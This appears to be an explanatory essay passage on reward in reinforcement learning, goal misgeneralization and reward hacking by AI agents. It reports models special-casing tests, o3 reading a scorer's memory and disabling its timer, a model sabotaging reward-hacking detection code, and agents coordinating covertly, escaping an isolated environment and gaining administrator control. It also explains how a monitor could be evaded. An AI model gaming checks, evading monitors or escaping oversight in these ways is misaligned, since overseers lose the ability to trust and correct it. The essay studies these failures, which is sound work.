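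Other failures are easier to repair. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards based only on the current situation and action cannot express certain tasks. For example, a robot might have to press a different button in each of two rooms, in either order. The correct button in the second room depends on which one it pressed in the first, and the current situation and action don't include that information. The problem is solved if the reward can also depend on a record of the first press.

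Bowling and colleagues allow the preferences in the theorem to be either the agent's own or its designer's, and in practice they are usually the designer's. The theorem then guarantees that a designer whose preferences fit the axioms can express them as a reward, but not that a system trained on that reward will have the same goal. For example, a parent who pays a child a dollar for every book read has expressed a goal as a reward, but the child may come to love reading, care mainly about the money, or prefer short books. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes a goal as a measure of success from a goal as a state that the system aims for.

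### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents generally do not optimize reward. The argument starts from the policy gradient update, which strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action and so makes them more likely to run again in similar situations. The policy need not receive the reward as an input or represent it.

Suppose a robot earns a reward each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the computations active just before the reward, which are those for recognizing trash, grasping it and finding the can. Later the robot learns that pressing a certain button delivers the reward directly. Its training has not given it a reason to press the button. If it aims at clean rooms, it might even have a reason not to, because it could predict that pressing would reinforce more pressing and that it would then stop cleaning.

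In reply to the natural objection that selecting agents for high reward should favor agents that want reward, Turner argued that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the target in a maze is always the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet it produced people who care more about food, friends and love than about how many descendants they have.

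The convergence proofs don't settle the question either. The proof for Q-learning assumes an agent that keeps trying every action in every state, which, read literally, includes using every addictive drug. Real agents don't explore like this, and an agent that never tries a drug need not end up seeking it.

This shows that a desire for reward does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but such a desire could still be likely, depending on which computations exist when training begins. Turner has since accepted part of this point. His original argument assumed that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen, but a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning starts. In 2025 he therefore considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022. He still predicted that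 ordinary training would not produce a model that reliably prefers getting reward to finishing its task when it cannot do both.

### Agents that plan for reward

Turner's argument was about policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, and it is weaker for systems that plan. A program optimizes reward by design if it predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction. AlphaGo Zero comes close to this, since its search favors moves that lead to a predicted win.

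Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced planner of this kind would interfere with how its reward reaches it. In their thought experiment, a box displays a number for how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent could test them by holding a paper with a different number in front of the lens, and the result would favor the second hypothesis. Its best plan would then be to control what the camera sees.

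People would switch off an agent they caught doing this, so its plan would have to include stopping them. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains why the agent would not stop at a modest level of security. If further action reduced its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it would take that action, because its objective gives no weight to harm to anyone else.

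The argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen discusses the first five in the interview, and Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* includes the sixth in its summary of the paper.

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. | A narrow task may not require any such hypothesis. |
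| It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognizes when information is worth getting. | Cohen has designed an agent that does not plan this way. |
| It has no strong bias toward the hypothesis that its designers intended. | For a chess program, "winning brings reward" is far simpler than any theory about the computer that runs the game. |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little. | A program that can only move chess pieces has no obvious way to run the test. |
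| Its possible actions are rich enough to allow interference. | It may be impossible for an agent isolated with its operator, if its task ends before the operator leaves. |
| It would probably defeat a weaker opponent in any contest that it could win. | A board game starts even, but people would start out in control of the hardware. |

Turner's objection applies before any of these, because the argument starts with an agent that chooses its actions to maximize reward. Cohen's case for the first assumption is a partial answer. To do well at a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 tries at each, an agent has to work out what earns reward in each new game, test its guesses and act on the best one. If valuable work in the real world is similar, training could favor agents that reason explicitly about reward. This pressure toward reward-seeking is plausible, but an agent could also learn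 to look for whatever the task seems to require and never consider the signal that delivers the reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other hazards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still skillfully reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues an aim that matched the intended one only during training.

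An agent that runs to the right will also hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that cycled at random through three rightward moves. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding hazards better. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Their paper promotes their company's method, which reached 71.70% after a person chose between two candidate goals, but the comparison between the ordinary agent and the simple program doesn't depend on that method. The agent in the original experiment may not have been completely indifferent to the coin, however, because Langosco and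 colleagues found that it missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin would have.

They also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall where the coin used to be, by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right, through it, every time. The system's critic, however, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. The critic and the part of the system that chose actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

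Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. This remedy is harder to apply when nobody has noticed that the training fails to separate two aims.

Running right might be a habit rather than a goal. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compared how well an agent's path is predicted by assuming it is heading for a particular square and by assuming it is following an arbitrary rule. On a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a policy that went to the target's old position was goal-directed. The figure was about 7% for a policy that got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation is impractical for anything as large as CoinRun, but it shows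 how a system can fail at its designer's goal and still be goal-directed.

The CoinRun result counts against the idea that a trained system simply acquires the goal its reward expresses. It is also hard to reconcile with Samuel's account of derived intentions, because running right helped the agent reach the coin in training, but nobody intended it to keep running right when that led away from the coin. The result fits Turner's view that training strengthens whatever accompanies reward. It cannot show whether an agent would come to want reward itself, because this agent saw only the game's images and had no way to reach the reward signal.

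### A model that reasons about its own training

A language model, by contrast, could know that it is being trained on reward and reason about how the training will change it. Suppose such a model has to choose between the answer it believes is right and the answer its graders seem to expect. It writes that giving the expected answer will stop training from making it less honest, and then gives that answer.

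Taken at face value, this reasoning would mean that the model's goal is honesty and that reward is a means to it.

But written reasoning is uncertain evidence of why a model acts as it does. A model's pretraining text contains many discussions of AI systems that resist retraining, and the model may be repeating that pattern. The model in the example might also give the expected answer only because expected answers usually earn reward. A more informative test would be to vary whether a model believes it is in training and see whether its choices change.

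### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton is skeptical of language models for a different reason. He argues that predicting text is not a goal, because a prediction does nothing to change what comes next, and that an agent has to learn from the consequences of its own actions. In July 2026 he left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed. According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), the lab wants to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas.

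One reply is that this describes pretraining, and the leading language models now also go through a great deal of reinforcement learning. A model that edits a program, runs the tests and tries again changes its environment, and its reward depends on the result. Such training sets a goal by the standard of Sutton's own reward hypothesis.

The reply does not meet his demand for continual learning. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed until its developer trains it again, so a mistake it makes with one user does not change how it treats the next. This limits what the model can learn from experience, but it doesn't prevent it from pursuing an aim it has already acquired. The CoinRun agent, for example, had already stopped learning when it ran past the coin.

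## Why does reward hacking occur, and what risks from AI agents does it point to?

The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal even though its reward was exactly what its designers wanted. In *reward hacking*, the reward itself is flawed, and a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Reinforcement learning tends to encourage this wherever cheating is easier than doing the task.

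### How training can favor cheating

Suppose a company trains a language model to write code and gives a reward of 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. One task asks for a function that adds up all the prime numbers below a given number, and the tests try 10 and 100. The model can cheat by writing a function that returns 17 for 10 and 1,060 for 100 instead of calculating the sum. This function passes both tests but is useless for any other number. Programmers call this special-casing the tests.

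Across many such tasks, honest attempts pass 20% of the time and cheating attempts pass 90% of the time. The model starts by cheating in 5% of its attempts, so its expected reward is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.235. The policy-gradient rule compares each reward with this figure. On average, cheating attempts earn 0.665 more than this and honest attempts earn 0.035 less, so training makes cheating more common.

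| Share of attempts that cheat | Expected reward | Average advantage of cheating | Average advantage of honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.235 | +0.665 | −0.035 |
| 50% | 0.55 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| 95% | 0.865 | +0.035 | −0.665 |

Training still reinforces good code, because at the start of training an honest attempt that passes earns 0.765 more than expected. But four in five honest attempts fail, and together the failures have a larger effect than the successes. This would change if the model could pass more than 90% of its honest attempts. Cheating would also never take hold if the model never tried it, since training can only reinforce what the model does.

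One remedy is a monitor that gives a reward of 0 to any attempt it catches cheating. In this example, it would have to catch more than 78% of the cheating attempts that pass the tests to remove their advantage. The ones it misses still earn 1, so the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, warns against this remedy for that reason in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It would rather use a monitor to find the loophole and then fix the tests.

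Loopholes also exist when the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The language model learned to mention them, OpenAI trained later models on its answers, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

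### From a racing boat to o3

In the best-known early case of reward hacking, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

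Barto warned in 2019 that any method based on optimization can produce such surprises, and that some could be dangerous. He compared a badly designed reward to the wish of King Midas, whose touch turned his food and his daughter to gold. He thought the problem was less serious in simulations, where the best-known applications of reinforcement learning then ran, than in the physical world, where an agent could hurt someone while still learning. He also took some comfort in engineers' centuries of experience managing the risks of optimization.

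The agent steering the boat had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that it was cheating. Language models understand much better what people want, but METR found that this did not stop them from cheating. In one test, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The code o3 wrote searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism for measuring the code's speed. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

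How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may have both given it the idea of cheating and made cheating easier. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

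METR then added various instructions to one task, ran o3 on each version 20 times, and counted how often its first response described a plan to cheat.

| Added instruction, paraphrased | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

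A difference of ten percentage points is only two runs, so these figures do not show that any of the instructions reduced cheating or that the first one increased it. But the instructions were far from enough to stop the cheating. By contrast, METR knew of only one case of a person cheating this way on its tasks, even though it paid people more for higher scores.

### When cheating spreads to other behavior

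Cheating on a coding test does little damage in itself, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat could change how a model behaved elsewhere. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had trained it to do. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

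Rogero notes that training on human feedback stopped the misbehavior in casual conversations but not in more complex tasks. The researchers got better results from a small change to the training prompt, which told the model that cheating was acceptable. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

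A plausible explanation is that rewarding forbidden cheating also strengthens a general tendency to break rules, whereas permitted cheating is compatible with following instructions. The two prompts produced very different models even though the cheating and the reward were the same, which is further evidence that the reward alone does not determine what a system comes to aim for.

The experiment shows what can happen in training, but not how often it does, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose environments where cheating would work. The remedy may also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehavior until something in the context triggers it. For example, a model might behave well in most tests but badly when a prompt resembles the ones from its training.

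### What a cheating rate measures

The security firm Gray Swan launched the most recent comparison across companies, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the firm ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

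Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and the earlier Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank aren't reliable, but the gap between Astra and Flash is too large to be explained by them.

These rates don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning on a model, because the models also differ in their pretraining, safety training and general ability, and the tracker does not compare each one with a version that had no reinforcement learning. The ranking doesn't suggest a simple relationship between reinforcement learning and cheating either. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which together devote more than half of their computing to post-training, by SemiAnalysis's estimate.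 The model also receives no reward during a test, so cheating in one is at most evidence of a habit that it acquired earlier, as METR points out about its own results.

Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning isolates the effect better. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) did this with four pairs of models in eight settings. In one setting, a model had to summarize several articles, but the file for one was empty, and making up a summary counted as cheating. In all four pairs, the model cheated more after reinforcement learning, by between 32% and 170%. (An increase of 170% would take a rate of 10% to 27%.) On average, cheating rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits with much of the training being on code.

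This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning increases cheating, although part of the rise may reflect greater ability. Some of the earlier models made too little progress in the harder settings to cheat. In one of the four pairs, the models also differed in whether they had been trained on people's preferences.

OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tested more directly what a model learns to aim for. As Rogero describes it, they trained o3 to hold beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program wanted, and observed what it did when these conflicted. It strongly favored the grader, and increasingly so in later stages of its training. This counts somewhat against Turner's prediction that ordinary training would not produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task, though siding with a grader in an artificial test is not quite the same as wanting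 reward.

Circumstances can also change how often agents cheat, with no further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, and had no earlier work to look at, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

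Clearer instructions can reduce cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, a much larger effect than METR found with its short requests. However, four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

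This kind of failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues in which models learned to detect pneumonia from labeled chest scans. The models picked up on which hospital a scan came from, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, and they did much worse on scans from elsewhere. Any training that relies on an imperfect measure can go wrong in this way. In reinforcement learning, the system also actively searches for whatever raises the measure, and it may be able to change the thing being measured.

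### From cheating to power

In 2025 METR considered the cheating it had seen relatively benign, because the models described what they were doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to isolate them. Faisal reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents then escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

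There had been warning signs. According to Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of AI catastrophe, OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal software system for over two months. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed. The company revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate.

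The agents apparently wanted communication and access only because these helped them get a high score, but both would be useful for many other aims too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws the related conclusion that agents inside the leading AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

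Turner and colleagues gave the general idea a mathematical form in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They treated power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and proved that in many environments the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown.

For example, suppose an agent has two choices. The first leads to shutdown, while the second lets it go on to any one of three other end states. If the rewards for the four end states are independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. An agent that always gets the highest available reward would therefore avoid shutdown 75% of the time, even without any desire to survive. With 99 other end states, the figure would be 99%.

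The result depends on the assumption about rewards. If the three other states always had the same reward, the agent would be choosing between two random numbers, and the figure would fall to 50%. Designers also don't pick rewards at random. If they gave shutdown the highest reward, the best policy would always be to shut down.

A larger gap is that the theorem is about optimal policies, not the ones that training produces. An agent that earned a moderate reward by shutting down in its early attempts might keep shutting down and never discover a better state. Turner has since warned against using the theorem to predict how trained systems will behave, and has written that he sometimes fantasizes about retracting the paper. He still endorses a 2022 sequel that extends the result to many non-optimal ways of making decisions. The theorem explains why power would be useful for many goals, but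 the Hugging Face incident is better evidence that trained agents sometimes seek it.

### Ban, replace or correct

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These are systems designed to choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. The proposal is based on Cohen's earlier argument about agents that interfere with their reward.

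The article argues that safety tests can't show whether a capable agent is safe. The agent might recognize a test and behave well until it was over, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape human control would itself be dangerous. Governments would therefore also need to control the resources required to build such agents. The ban's scope would be hard to define, because there is no agreed measure of how far ahead an agent must plan, or how capable it must be, for the ban to apply. Companies already train models on software tasks with hundreds of steps.

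Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2025, a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would develop theories to explain data and another would use them to answer questions, both with explicit estimates of uncertainty. The system could help with research. It could also act as a guard by estimating the chance that another system's planned action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

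A guard of this kind would have to be very accurate, or an agent trained against it could learn to exploit its errors, as with the monitor in the coding example. People could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then taking that action, and somebody probably would, because agents are useful and profitable.

David Silver and Sutton drew nearly the opposite conclusion in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn much more from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results, such as a user's heart rate for a fitness goal or exam results for learning a language. User feedback would adjust how these measurements combine into a reward. For example, if people became concerned about a system built to make paperclips, their feedback could change its reward before it used up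 the world's resources. Silver and Sutton admit this does not guarantee perfect alignment, but think people could correct a bad reward step by step.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that such agents could become very powerful, but he replied in 2025 that the proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved. An agent that can plan can also influence the feedback people give it. It could hide whatever would worry them, or prevent them from changing its reward, since a change would interfere with its current goals. Adjusting the reward would have fixed the CoastRunners boat because the boat could not anticipate the change.

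Silver and Sutton's approach thus depends on people noticing a problem and correcting it while they still can. The episode at OpenAI is not encouraging, since the company took more than two months to notice the first exploit and its fix worked for only days. However, the episode is not a clear case of what Byrnes fears, because Rogero describes agents that found a new loophole after OpenAI closed the old one, but not agents that tried to stop OpenAI from closing it.
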